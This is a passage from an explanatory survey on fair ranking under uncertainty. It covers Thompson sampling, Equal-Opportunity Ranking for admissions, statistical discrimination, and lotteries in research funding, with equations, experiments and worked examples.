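$$\sum_{x}\sum_{j} p_{x,j}\, E[v_x]\, w_j,$$

where $E[v_x]$ is the expected merit of person $x$ and $w_j$ is the weight of place $j$. Its limits are the φ-fairness condition for every person and every $k$, and the requirement that each person's chances and each place's chances add up to 1. A theorem by the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that some random choice among ordinary lists produces any such table of chances, so the employer can then draw an actual list. The researchers say the calculation is practical for several hundred people. Drawing a Thompson sampling list is much easier, since it takes only one draw per person and a sort.

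### The cost in simulations

They first tested the methods on MovieLens, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings. They defined a film's merit as its average rating across all users, which is unknown when only a few people have rated it. To create uncertainty, they gave the software a random 10% of the ratings and had it calculate a posterior for each film. For each of 18 genres, they ranked 40 films and repeated this 20 times with different films and ratings.

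They measured each list's utility as a fraction of a perfect list's utility, with the logarithmic weights used earlier. Thompson sampling scored less than one percentage point below sorting by expected rating. The drop was at most 2% even in the most extreme variations they tried, though they note that the industry would consider a drop of that size substantial. For values of φ between 0 and 1, the linear program achieved higher utility than mixing, especially when φ was large.

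A loss of one percentage point on this measure is not trivial, because the measure compresses differences between rankings. If the average ratings of 40 films were spread evenly between 2.5 and 4.5, a random order would still score about 0.94, only six points below a perfect order.

Thompson sampling can reduce the quality of a selection more when few people are chosen from many. In the earlier example of a shortlist of 50 from 1,000 applicants, sorting gave about 31 places to people who were truly among the best 50. Thompson sampling would give them about 25, and the average merit of the shortlist would fall from 1.85 to 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect choice would average 2.06. The noise in the scores already lowers the quality of the shortlist, and sampling lowers it further by adding as much random variation to the ranking as the posterior contains.

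Some strong applicants also lose under sampling. The applicant with a merit of 2.0 missed the sorted shortlist 37% of the time and would miss the sampled one 53% of the time. But an applicant with a merit of 1.0, who is in the true top 16%, would have an 8% chance of a place instead of 5%. Sampling is fair given what the employer knows, but it gives the employer no new information about the applicants.

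But suppose ten employers with pools like this one all used the same score. If they sorted by it, the strong applicant would still miss all ten shortlists 37% of the time, because the same unlucky score would keep her off every list. If each employer drew its own sample, she would miss all ten only about 9% of the time.

### The test at the conference

The KDD recommender calculated a relevance score for each user and paper, mainly from how similar the paper's text was to the user's recent publications. The score may be wrong for a paper on a new subject, because such a paper resembles nobody's earlier work.

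The researchers had no data from which to estimate how wrong the relevance scores were. They reasoned that because peer reviewers had accepted every paper, each must interest some attendees, so a paper with low scores for everyone was probably one whose readers the software had failed to identify. They gave each paper a normal distribution around its score and set the standard deviation so that the paper's highest score for any user, plus two standard deviations, equaled 1.1. A paper whose highest score was 1.0 got a standard deviation of 0.05, while one whose highest score was 0.2 got 0.45, enough to move it far up some users' lists.

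Of the 923 people who signed up, 461 used the system. The control group saw papers sorted by score, and the other group saw papers sorted by scores drawn from the distributions. Each page listed five papers.

| | Sorted | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 213 | 248 |
| Pages viewed per user | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Users who read an abstract | 92 (43%) | 101 (41%) |
| Abstracts read per user | 3.72 | 2.68 |
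| Users who added a paper to their calendar | 51 (24%) | 50 (20%) |
| Calendar entries per user | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| Users who opened a PDF | 40 (19%) | 52 (21%) |
| PDFs opened per user | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Users who bookmarked a paper | 16 (8%) | 13 (5%) |
| Bookmarks per user | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The sampled lists spread attention more evenly. If a paper counts as seen when a user reached its page, the number of papers in the lowest band of exposure fell by about half. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same exposure and rises as exposure becomes more concentrated, fell from 0.330 to 0.300.

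No difference in user behavior was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to harm users much, but the test was too small to rule out harm. Users of the sampled lists read 28% fewer abstracts and made 41% fewer calendar entries on average. The share who read at least one abstract was two percentage points lower, but the data are compatible with anything from about 12 points lower to 7 points higher. A few very active users also had a large influence on the averages. In the sampled group, 13 people made all 152 bookmarks.

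The test was easier with papers than it would be with job applicants. Reviewers had already removed the unsuitable papers, so the researchers had a reason to attribute low scores to missing information. An employer has no such reason, because an applicant who scores low for every job may simply lack the skills. The average user also looked at about 54 papers, so misplacing one did little harm. Each of the 248 users got a separately randomized ranking, so a paper ranked low by chance in one list could rank higher in another. A vacancy usually has only one shortlist, which makes it harder to decide whether to leave the choice to chance, a question research funders have also had to face.

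### Why a sorted list is unstable

A sorted list also depends on chance differences in how the software was trained. Devic and colleagues call a ranking method stable if small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in each person's chance of getting each place in the list. A method that always returns the same list for the same predictions can't be stable unless it ignores the predictions.

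The jump described earlier for two people also occurs in longer lists. If two sets of predictions give different lists, then as one set gradually changes into the other, someone's chance of getting a certain place must at some point jump from 100% to 0%. A fixed list also can't treat two people with identical predictions alike, because the method has to put one first for some other reason, such as the order of the files.

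Thompson sampling avoids the jump. Suppose merit is a yes-or-no matter, being suitable or not, and the scores are each person's probability of being suitable. If one person's probability is $p$ and another's is $q$, the first comes out ahead when only she draws "suitable", and half the time when the draws are the same. Her chance of first place is

$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q).$$

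With scores of 0.72 for Jonas and 0.70 for Ida, Jonas comes first 51% of the time. If a retrained model raises Ida's score to 0.73, his chance falls to 49.5%. Sorting by score would have moved him from always first to always second.

With more people and more than two levels of merit, the argument compares draws from the old and new predictions, made together so that each person's two draws agree as often as possible. The probability that a person's two draws differ is then half the total change in that person's predicted probabilities. If nobody's draws differ, the two lists are the same, so nobody's chance of any place can change by more than half the sum of these changes over all people. Devic and colleagues prove a bound twice as large by a longer route, and give an example in which the chance changes by exactly half the sum, so no smaller bound is possible.

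The researchers checked this by training pairs of small neural networks. They trained 15 pairs on Californian census records to predict who had a job, and another 15 on the records of 4,424 students to predict who would drop out, stay enrolled or graduate. The two networks in a pair started out identical and saw the same data, so they differed only because of random steps in the training. The researchers then had both networks in each pair rank the same random groups of 30 people.

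| Average change between the two networks | Census | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All predicted probabilities, added up | 0.971 | 0.653 |
| Largest change in anyone's chance of any place, sorted list | 0.947 | 0.680 |
| Largest change in anyone's chance of any place, Thompson sampling | 0.011 | 0.012 |

For a sorted list, the largest change is 1 if anyone moves and 0 if nobody does. The middle row therefore means that retraining changed the sorted list about 95% of the time for the census records and 68% of the time for the students. In the census data, retraining changed the average person's predicted probability by only 1.6 percentage points.

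The changes under sampling are larger than they look. With 30 people, the average chance of holding any one place is only 3.3%, so a change of 1.1 points is about a third of that, and changes across several places can add up. Sampling also keeps each person's chances stable, but not the list itself. Two lists sampled from the same predictions will usually differ, probably more than two sorted lists from different networks would. For an applicant who just missed the cut-off, the benefit is real but limited. Her result depended on a draw whose odds fairly reflected the evidence, instead of on an accident that would count against her every time.

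The employer also loses something under this formula, because an applicant with a 95% chance of being suitable comes ahead of one with a 20% chance in only 87.5% of lists. Devic and colleagues measured the utility of the lists on a scale from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the sorted one. With groups of 20 people, sampling scored 0.73 on the census data and 0.85 on the student data, while a random order scored 0.54 and 0.55. Sampling kept about 40% of sorting's advantage over a random order on the census data and two thirds of it on the student data. The loss is much larger than in the film simulations because this scale leaves out the merit that any order would include.

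### A wrong posterior

Jonas came first 61% of the time when the two scores were measurements of merit with a normal error, and 51% of the time when the same scores were probabilities of being suitable. Both calculations are correct, but an employer needs to know which description fits its scores to run the method properly. Overstating the uncertainty loses information about who is better, while understating it produces a list hardly different from a sorted one.

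Checking a posterior for one individual is practically impossible, because each person has only one career, but checking it for groups is more realistic. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average predicted probability matches the true average, within a small error α (alpha), for every group on a chosen list (for example, women aged 45 to 65). A predictor is multicalibrated if the match also holds among members of each group who got similar predictions. Developers have efficient ways to train predictors with either property.

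Devic and colleagues' main theorem is that Thompson sampling carries these properties over from the predictor to the ranking. If the predictor is multiaccurate, each group's average chance of each place is close to what it would be if the sampling used everyone's true probabilities. Sorting doesn't guarantee this. If two types of people are each 50% likely to be suitable, but the predictor gives one type 50.1% and the other 49.9%, sorting puts everyone of the first type above everyone of the second. Sampling puts a person of the first type ahead of one of the second 50.1% of the time.

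The guarantee is weak for long lists, however. It allows an error of α multiplied by the number of people and the number of levels of merit. With 30 people, yes-or-no merit and an α of 0.001, the allowed error is 0.06, which is more than a person's average chance of holding any given place. The real error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The ranking also doesn't correct the predictor's errors. Nor does it equalise the harm that uncertainty does to different groups, a problem that matters for college admissions.

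Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, question whether a posterior can justify randomness at all. They prove that an organisation which trusts its probabilities can always maximise its expected utility with a fixed choice, because a lottery's expected utility is an average over its possible choices and can't exceed that of the best one. They direct this argument at a Swiss research funder that defended its lottery as a way to make better decisions. Singh and colleagues instead justify randomness as fairness to the people being ranked, and accept a loss of utility.

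Goldberg and colleagues also point out that an organisation that doesn't trust its probabilities has little reason to draw lists from them. They suggest giving each candidate only a range of plausible quality and treating two candidates as comparable when their ranges overlap. This needs weaker assumptions, but it doesn't account for how much the ranges overlap, so a candidate who is almost certainly worse than another may still count as comparable.

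### Making the ranker pay for its ignorance

When an employer ranks candidates by expected merit, most of the harm from its ignorance falls on the candidates it knows little about. Singh and colleagues argue that a fairness requirement shifts part of that harm to the employer, which gives it a reason to learn more.

In their example, a job site recommends one person. One well-known group contains a single suitable candidate, with a merit of 1, and the site knows who she is. A minority group of $n$ people also contains a single suitable candidate, with a slightly higher merit of 1 + ε (epsilon, a small number), but the site has no idea which of them it is. Everyone else has a merit of 0. For instance, the minority group could have ten people and ε could be 0.05.

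| | Merit the site gets now | Merit if it learned who is best | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that maximises merit | 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Site that must be 1-fair | 0.105 | 1.05 | 0.945 |

The first site recommends the candidate it knows and has almost no reason to find out about the others. The fair site must recommend each minority candidate 10% of the time, because each has a 10% chance of being the best. It would therefore pay up to 19 times as much as the first site for a test that identified the best candidate. The fairness rule pushes the site to learn about candidates, much as an employer does when it interviews people partly to learn about them.

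The example is extreme. Until the site learns more, nine out of ten of its recommendations go to unsuitable people, and the known candidate, who is nearly as good as the best, gets none. Singh and colleagues list as an open question whether fairness always increases the reward for learning. Instead of learning more, the site could also claim more certainty than it has, which takes no effort. If its posterior is too narrow, a fair list will look like one sorted by estimated relevance. The incentive therefore works as intended only if someone outside the site checks the posterior, which Singh and colleagues say should ideally be open to audit.

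### Later work on random rankings

Later work extends the argument for chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a scarce good, based on grounds such as need or merit. On this view, a stronger claim should bring a better chance of getting the good, but people with weaker claims should still have some chance. If two applicants are known to have claims of 0.9 and 0.8, a lottery in proportion to their claims chooses them 53% and 47% of the time. Thompson sampling would always choose the first, because their merits are known. Jain and colleagues therefore argue for randomness even when the scores are perfect, and an employer who thinks that only the best applicant has a claim to the job will reject their premise. They are also concerned about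 people whom many decision-makers reject for the same reason, and that concern doesn't depend on the premise, as the calculation with ten employers shows.

In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) propose a simpler way to keep chances stable, the Clipped Linear Lottery. It selects nobody below one score and everybody above a higher one, and between the two the chance of selection rises in a straight line. In one of their examples, with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. They prove that the method's worst-case loss of quality is close to the smallest possible for any equally stable method. It needs no posterior, and the strongest and weakest candidates don't depend on luck. But someone has to choose the slope of the line, and the method treats a score the same whether it rests on a lot of evidence or very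 little.

Outside hiring, companies already use sampled rankings to choose what to show their customers. *FARE*, by Chinta, Vinh Tran and Katukuri (2026) of the bank JPMorganChase, treats drawing scores from their distributions as the ordinary starting point for arranging items on a screen. In a simulation with five items and a target of 20% for each, sampling gave the top place to one item 28% of the time and to another only 11.5% of the time. The paper adds a correction that raises items that have had too little exposure. The correction is larger where the prediction is more uncertain, because changing the order there loses fewer clicks. Under the axiom, unequal shares are fair if they match each item's chance of being best. The bank's targets come from elsewhere, such as contracts with content providers, and sampling was not designed to meet them.

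Fairness targets for groups raise a similar difficulty. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026; a different Singh) proves that sorting people by scores cannot always achieve the best balance between utility and group fairness, even when the method draws each person's score at random. This is because group fairness depends on who else is on the list, which an individual's score doesn't take into account.

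Suppose one man and two women are equally suitable, and the three places in the ranking get exposures of 1, 0.63 and 0.50. The most even arrangement puts the man in the middle, where he gets 0.63 and the women get 0.75 on average. If the score depends only on suitability and gender, both women have the same score, so sorting puts the man first or last and the gap grows to at least 0.31. Drawing each person's score independently at random can put him in the middle at most half the time, because nothing ensures that one woman scores above him and the other below. A method that adjusts the finished list, as LinkedIn's does, can put him there every time. In the researchers' experiments, a search that kept several partial lists while filling the places came closer to the best possible trade-offs than scoring did.

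## College admissions when one group's scores are less certain

Random rankings can be fair to each person given the information the software has about her, but it may have far more information about one group than another. Because of this disparate uncertainty, a list can leave out nearly all the suitable people in the second group.

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) uses the example of a selective college with 12,000 applicants and 500 places. Software estimates the probability that each applicant is qualified, meaning that the staff would want to admit her if they read her whole file. The staff read files from the highest probability to the lowest until the class is full.

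| Applicants | Number | Probability of being qualified | Expected number qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group, strong records | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Majority group, others | 9,000 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Minority group | 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 |

About 10% of the applicants in each group are qualified. The software has plenty of data on majority applicants and can distinguish most of the qualified ones from the rest. It has little data on individual minority applicants, so it gives each of them the group's average score.

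If the software sorts by probability, the staff fill the class after about 556 files, all from majority applicants with a probability of 0.9. They never open a file from any of the 200 qualified minority applicants. But the probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem.

Rastogi and Joachims think a fair list should do as well for each group as a lottery would. With 1,190 qualified people for 500 places, a lottery among them would admit about 42% of the qualified people in each group. The paper does not calculate how much reading this would take, but its figures imply that the staff would have to read about 462 majority files to find 416 qualified people, and about 840 minority files to find 84. The total is 1,303 files, 2.3 times as many as with sorting.

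### Equal-Opportunity Ranking

Rastogi and Joachims call their method Equal-Opportunity Ranking. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ is qualified, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the sums of these probabilities in groups A and B, which are the expected numbers of qualified people. A list meets their standard if, for every $k$,

$$\frac{1}{R_A}\sum_{i \in A,\ \text{top } k} p_i \;=\; \frac{1}{R_B}\sum_{i \in B,\ \text{top } k} p_i.$$

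In words, wherever the reader stops, she should have seen the same share of each group's qualified people. An exact match is usually impossible because each place goes to a whole person, so the method keeps the gap between the two shares small:

1. Sort each group by probability, highest first.
2. Take the first remaining person from each group, and work out what the gap would be if that person got the next place.
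3. Give the place to whichever of the two leaves the smaller gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is full.

A second example in the paper, with 25 candidates for a medical trial, is small enough to follow by hand. Group A has 17 people with many diagnostic test results. Their probabilities of being eligible are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and, for the other twelve, 0.05. Group B has eight people who never had such tests. Three of them have a probability of 0.6, two have 0.5 and three have 0.4. Each group has four eligible people on average, so someone with a 0.9 adds 22.5 percentage points to her group's share and someone with a 0.6 adds 15. In the table, a positive gap means group A is ahead.

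| Place | Gap if A gets the place | Gap if B gets the place | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +22.5 | −15 | B, 0.6 |
| 2 | +7.5 | −30 | A, 0.9 |
| 3 | +30 | −7.5 | B, 0.6 |
| 4 | +15 | −22.5 | A, 0.9 |
| 5 | +35 | 0 | B, 0.6 |

The first four places contain 3.0 eligible people on average. Sorting everyone by probability would have raised that to 3.3, but all four places would have gone to people from group A.

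The gap can never be larger than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p_A}{R_A} + \frac{p_B}{R_B}\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the highest probabilities in each group. To see why, let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the next person from A and from B would raise their groups' shares. The two possible new gaps are $a + b$ apart. If they lie on opposite sides of zero, the smaller one is at most half of $a + b$. If both lie on the same side, the method picks the one nearer zero, which is smaller than the gap it started with. And because each group is sorted, $a$ and $b$ are never larger than they were for the first place.

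The limit is 18.75 points in the medical example but only 0.07 points in the admissions example, where each person is a tiny part of her group. Rastogi and Joachims also prove that the method finds nearly as many qualified people as any other list with an equally small gap. Where the gap is exactly zero, as at the fifth place above, no other list with equal shares finds more qualified people.

With more than two groups, the method compares the group furthest ahead with the one furthest behind. No one has to decide in advance which group is disadvantaged.

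### Quotas, exposure rules and Thompson sampling

Most fairness rules for rankings either divide places among groups by size or divide exposure among them by relevance. Neither approach helps the minority applicants much in the admissions example. The table shows how many files the staff must read under each method to find 500 qualified people, and what share of each group's qualified people they admit. These figures are calculations from the example, not results in the paper.

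| Method | Files read | Qualified majority admitted | Qualified minority admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by probability | 556 | 51% | 0% |
| Quota by group size | 652 | 49% | 5% |
| Thompson sampling | 716 | 49% | 6% |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,303 | 42% | 42% |
| Random order | 5,042 | 42% | 42% |

The quota gives the minority one place in six on the reading list, because it is a sixth of the applicants. But the staff find a qualified person in nine of ten majority files and only one of ten minority files, so reading both groups' files at the same rate leads to very unequal admissions. The usual reason for preferring such quotas, given in *hyperFA\*IR* (2025), is that equal opportunity requires knowing who is really qualified. Rastogi and Joachims avoid this requirement by adding up each applicant's probability of being qualified, which gives the number of qualified people in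 a group without identifying them.

Exposure rules require each group's share of the total exposure to match its share of the expected number of qualified people. The minority has 16.8% of the qualified people here, so it should get 16.8% of the exposure. With the logarithmic weights used earlier, it already gets about 18% in the sorted list, because its members fill places 1,001 to 3,000 and the list is very long. Under an exposure rule, the majority would therefore have slightly too little exposure, even though the staff stop reading at place 556, before they reach anyone in the minority.

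Thompson sampling ranks the applicants who draw "qualified" first. A minority applicant draws "qualified" one time in ten, whether or not she is qualified, so the staff read the files of only 6% of the qualified minority applicants. They read the files of 54% of the applicants with a 0.9 probability of being qualified. Sampling still meets the fairness axiom described earlier, but because the evidence about each minority applicant is weak, the axiom guarantees her only a small chance of having her file read.

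Equal-Opportunity Ranking has its own drawbacks. About 84 qualified majority applicants lose places to qualified minority applicants. The college also has to read more files, which takes roughly 250 extra hours at 20 minutes per file. If its staff have time for only 556 files, they will find about 213 qualified people instead of 500. The method suits only colleges that can do the extra reading.

### Simulations, census records and Amazon searches

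Rastogi and Joachims first compared the methods on invented candidates. In the hardest setting, each group had about 30 people, and the software's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for group A and mostly near one half for group B. In the easiest setting, they were close to 0 or 1 for both groups. The researchers measured unfairness by adding up the size of the gap at every place in the list, and effectiveness by how much better a list was than a random order at finding qualified people. The table shows averages over 100 simulations.

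| Method | Unfairness, hardest setting | Effectiveness, hardest setting | Unfairness, easiest setting | Effectiveness, easiest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by probability | 15.4 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| Quota by group size | 11.1 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| Exposure rule | 9.2 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 11.8 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| One random order | 6.0 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1.1 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 14.6 |

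Equal-Opportunity Ranking had low unfairness, as expected, because it minimises that measure, so its effectiveness is more informative. It lost about 14% of sorting's advantage over a random order in the hardest setting and almost none in the easiest. A single random order was less even than one might expect, because random ordering treats groups equally only on average.

The researchers then used 2018 US census records, counting people as qualified if they earned more than $50,000. They trained and calibrated a model, used it to rank people it had not seen, and checked the result against their real incomes. The gap stayed close to zero for Black and White people in Alabama and for four racial groups in New York. Sorting and quotas distributed the missed people less evenly. The test is useful because the probabilities were estimates, but a survey of incomes has no reviewers, applicants or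 missing outcomes.

Rastogi and Joachims also used the method to audit Amazon's search results, with rankings collected by journalists at The Markup. They compared Amazon's own brands with all other brands. At some depths in the rankings, Amazon's brands had a larger share of the estimated relevance than an even list would give them. Rastogi and Joachims don't treat this as proof of favouritism, because their model judged products by title, while Amazon may also use descriptions, star ratings and other information. An auditor of a hiring system would have the same difficulty without access to the system's own scores.

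### When the noisier group loses and when it gains

Economists studied the same problem in the 1970s under the name statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because of what their group suggests about them. The best-known early model is by Edmund Phelps (1972). Aigner and Cain (1977) set it out and criticise it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*. An employer sees a test score $y$, which is a worker's skill $q$ plus random error $u$. Its best estimate of her skill is

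$$\hat{q} = (1 - \gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma y, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(u)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the average skill in her group. The noisier the test, the smaller $\gamma$ is and the more the estimate shrinks towards the average. Suppose skill has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B. Then $\gamma$ is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. A score of 2 becomes an estimate of 1.6 for someone in group A and 1.0 for someone in group B, while a score of −2 becomes −1.6 and −1.0.

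Aigner and Cain point out that less certain scores do not by themselves lower a group's average pay. If the employer hires everyone and pays them what it expects them to produce, high scorers in the group with noisier scores lose and low scorers gain by the same amount. But if the employer hires only people above a cut-off, the group's average pay falls, because the low scorers who would have gained don't get jobs. In their extreme case, the test is perfect for White workers and useless for Black workers, and the employer hires only people it expects to be above average. Half of the White workers get jobs and no Black workers do, although the two groups are equally skilled. Aigner and Cain thought this model fitted college admissions better than the labour market.

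A pass mark has a similar effect on the people who get in. *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Borjas and Goldberg, 1978) gives an example in which each group has four applicants, two of them qualified. Two applicants from each group pass. In the first group both are qualified, but in the second only one is. The pass rates are the same, but an employer will find that its hires from the second group are worse on average and may pay them less.

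*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies a selector who doesn't know that one group's scores are noisier and picks the applicants with the highest scores, without shrinking them. The noisier group has more very high and very low scores, so it gets more than its share of places when the selector takes fewer than half of the applicants, and less than its share when the selector takes more than half. Shrinking the scores reverses both results. The table applies this to the two groups above, assuming they are the same size.

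| Share of all applicants selected | Raw scores: group A | Raw scores: group B (noisier) | Shrunk scores: group A | Shrunk scores: group B (noisier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 82.8% |

The admissions example combines shrunk scores with a strict cut-off. Calibrated probabilities are already shrunk, and the minority's have shrunk all the way to the average. If 3,000 files were read instead of 556, sorting by probability would favour the minority, because the staff would read all 2,000 of its files and miss the 90 qualified majority applicants whose probability is 0.01.

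When 10% of applicants are selected by raw score, group B, whose scores are noisier, gets more places than group A. Its strongest applicants can still be less likely to get in than equally strong applicants from group A. With a merit of 2.0, an applicant has a 65% chance in group B and a 78% chance in group A. Group B's extra places go to weaker applicants who were lucky. With shrunk scores, the chances at a merit of 2.0 are 48% in group B and 93% in group A.

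Emelianov and colleagues also prove that selecting the same proportion of each group always yields higher average merit than selecting by raw scores, if merit is distributed identically in both groups. With the numbers above, average merit is 1.36 for raw scores and 1.41 for equal proportions. Shrunk scores do slightly better, at 1.42, but using them requires knowing how noisy each group's scores are. The result can fail when selection has two stages and the second reveals everyone's true quality, as an interview might. Equal proportions on the shortlist can then lower the quality of the final choice, although the researchers found this loss to be much smaller than the gains in other cases.

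Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) analyse colleges that do shrink their estimates, in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*. In their model, a selective college knows exactly how biased and how noisy every part of an application is for each group. It can remove the bias completely, but not the effect of the noise. The group with less informative applications gets less than its share of places, and those admitted from it are weaker on average because the college can't identify its strongest applicants. Only the group's most exceptional applicants avoid the problem, because their estimates stay above the cut-off even after shrinking.

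More information can help this group most, but requiring it can also shut people out. Garg and colleagues show that if everyone can take an admissions test, dropping it always lowers the average merit of the students admitted from each group. If many members of one group can't take it, dropping it can raise both merit and diversity. They cite a study by Joshua Hyman, which found that for every ten poor students who scored well enough for college, another five would have done so but never took the test. Some American states now pay for the test and give it to all public-school students, which adds information without creating a barrier.

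The minority group does not always have the noisier scores. Aigner and Cain reported that the SAT, the main American admissions test, predicted college grades less well for Black students than for White students. In 2020, a University of California task force found that test scores predicted results better for under-represented groups than for others. Which group has the noisier scores seems to depend on the test, the college and the period. It can also be hard to tell from outside. For example, noisier scores might or might not explain women's higher churn on LinkedIn.

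### What the method takes for granted

Equal-Opportunity Ranking needs probabilities that are calibrated within each group. However, its list stays the same if every probability in a group is wrong by the same factor, because the method uses only each person's share of the group's total. Suppose the software predicts that 10% of the minority applicants are qualified, but each applicant's true probability is half the predicted one, so only 5% are. After 1,303 files, the staff have still found 42% of the qualified minority applicants (42 of 100), although they must read further to fill the class.

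Errors that affect only part of a group do more damage. If 5% of the 9,000 low-rated majority applicants are qualified instead of 1%, the majority has 1,350 qualified people instead of 990, and the staff find only 31% of them. This kind of error is also the hardest to discover, because the staff seldom read files that the software rates at 0.01. However, the method does produce more outcome data for the group with uncertain scores, which Rastogi and Joachims count as one of its benefits.

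It also assumes that the staff recognise every qualified person and never admit an unqualified one. If they instead accepted 5% of the unqualified applicants whose files they read, they would wrongly admit about 38 of the roughly 756 unqualified minority applicants among the 1,303 files, and about 2 of the roughly 46 unqualified majority applicants. Nearly a third of the minority students accepted would then be unqualified, and people might take this as evidence about the group when it only results from how many files the staff read. If the reviewers are prejudiced, the method gives each group an equal share of the people those reviewers would have liked.

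The groups must not overlap, so a college that wants to protect people by race, sex and family income has to put each combination into a separate group, and some of these will be small. The limit on the gap is looser when groups are smaller. With more than two groups, each group's highest probability is divided by its expected number of qualified people, and the limit is the largest result. A group with two qualified people on average and a highest probability of 0.9 allows a gap of 45 points.

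The law may be the largest obstacle. The method uses group membership to decide whose file to read next. Rastogi and Joachims argue that this avoids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, because the same rule applies to both groups and favours neither in advance. But the file of a majority applicant with a probability of 0.1 would not be read, while it would have a good chance of being read if the software listed her as a minority applicant. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023) notes that the US Supreme Court effectively prohibited race-based affirmative action in college admissions in 2023, so an American college probably couldn't use the method with racial groups. In hiring, Title VII has since 1991 barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. A college could instead group applicants by how much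 their files contain, for example by whether their school offers advanced courses. This would be closer to the cause of the problem and wouldn't classify anyone by race.

Some researchers would rather not use group membership at all. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) favors blindness over equal opportunity, using the example of conference papers from Germany and the United Kingdom. Reviewers who don't know a paper's country can judge it only on its quality. This works when the paper contains what reviewers need, but less well when one group's files contain less information, because a reader who doesn't know this can't allow for it. In a simulation by Garg and colleagues, a college that ignored group membership treated equally able applicants from the two groups less equally than one that used it, at every level of ability.

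By 1973, psychologists already had two competing definitions of a biased admissions test. Under T. Anne Cleary's, a test is unbiased if a given score predicts the same results in each group, which is much like calibration. Under Nancy Cole's, it is unbiased if people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in each group, which is close to equal opportunity. According to *Predictive validities* (2009), a polemical article, the first definition implies that tests favour minorities if they are biased at all, and the second implies that tests are biased against minorities. The article criticises test publishers for usually mentioning only the first. A college that knows less about one group's applicants generally can't satisfy both definitions, so it has to choose which matters more.

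### What one applicant gains

A guarantee for a group applies to its average, so it can hide large differences between members. In the admissions example, a qualified minority applicant has a 42% chance that the staff will read her file, if the software puts people with equal probabilities in random order. A qualified majority applicant with a probability of 0.9 has a 46% chance, down from 56% with sorting, and one with a probability of 0.01 has no chance. On average, there are 90 qualified majority applicants with a 0.01, and the software's estimates are further off for them than for any minority applicant. They count towards the majority's total, so the staff read more files from applicants with a 0.9, but none of theirs.

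Rastogi and Joachims acknowledge this. Their method, like LinkedIn's, keeps the order within each group, so it doesn't change fairness within a group. They leave open the question of how to be fair both within and between groups.

Some decisions can be less stable than others even when groups have equal acceptance and error rates. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives an example in which everyone in one group has a 0.6 probability of being suitable, while in another group half have 0.51 and half have 0.99. A system that accepts anyone above 0.5 would accept everyone in both groups, so their acceptance and error rates would be identical. But another equally accurate model could easily reject the people at 0.51 and would hardly ever reject those at 0.99.

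The benefit to minority applicants also depends on how the software breaks ties, which the method doesn't specify. All 2,000 have the same probability, and the staff will read 840 of their files. If the software breaks ties by surname or by the order in which files arrived, the same 1,160 people miss out at every college that uses it. If each college instead broke ties at random, every applicant would have the same chance at each one, regardless of the results elsewhere.

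## Research grants awarded partly by lot

Some research funders already break ties at random. In 2018, the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main research funder, began drawing lots between some proposals near its cut-off, or funding line. It started with a scheme that pays recent PhD graduates to work abroad for two years, where a rejection can change a career.

Funders have good reason to doubt the order of proposals near the funding line. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis that simulated how 2,705 applications would have fared with different reviewers. Of the 620 applications that had won grants, 59% lost in some of the simulations. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021), which explains the Swiss method, quotes two scientists who call the usual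 system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random".

### From votes to ranks

In the scheme that Heyard and colleagues describe, each panel member scores proposals from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). Their statistical model treats the score that member $j$ gives proposal $i$ as a sum:

$$y_{ij} = \bar{y} + \theta_i + \lambda_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average of all scores, $\theta_i$ is how far the proposal's quality lies above or below average, $\lambda_{ij}$ reflects how generous the member is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. Panel members score mostly the same proposals, so the model can estimate how generous each member is and correct for it.

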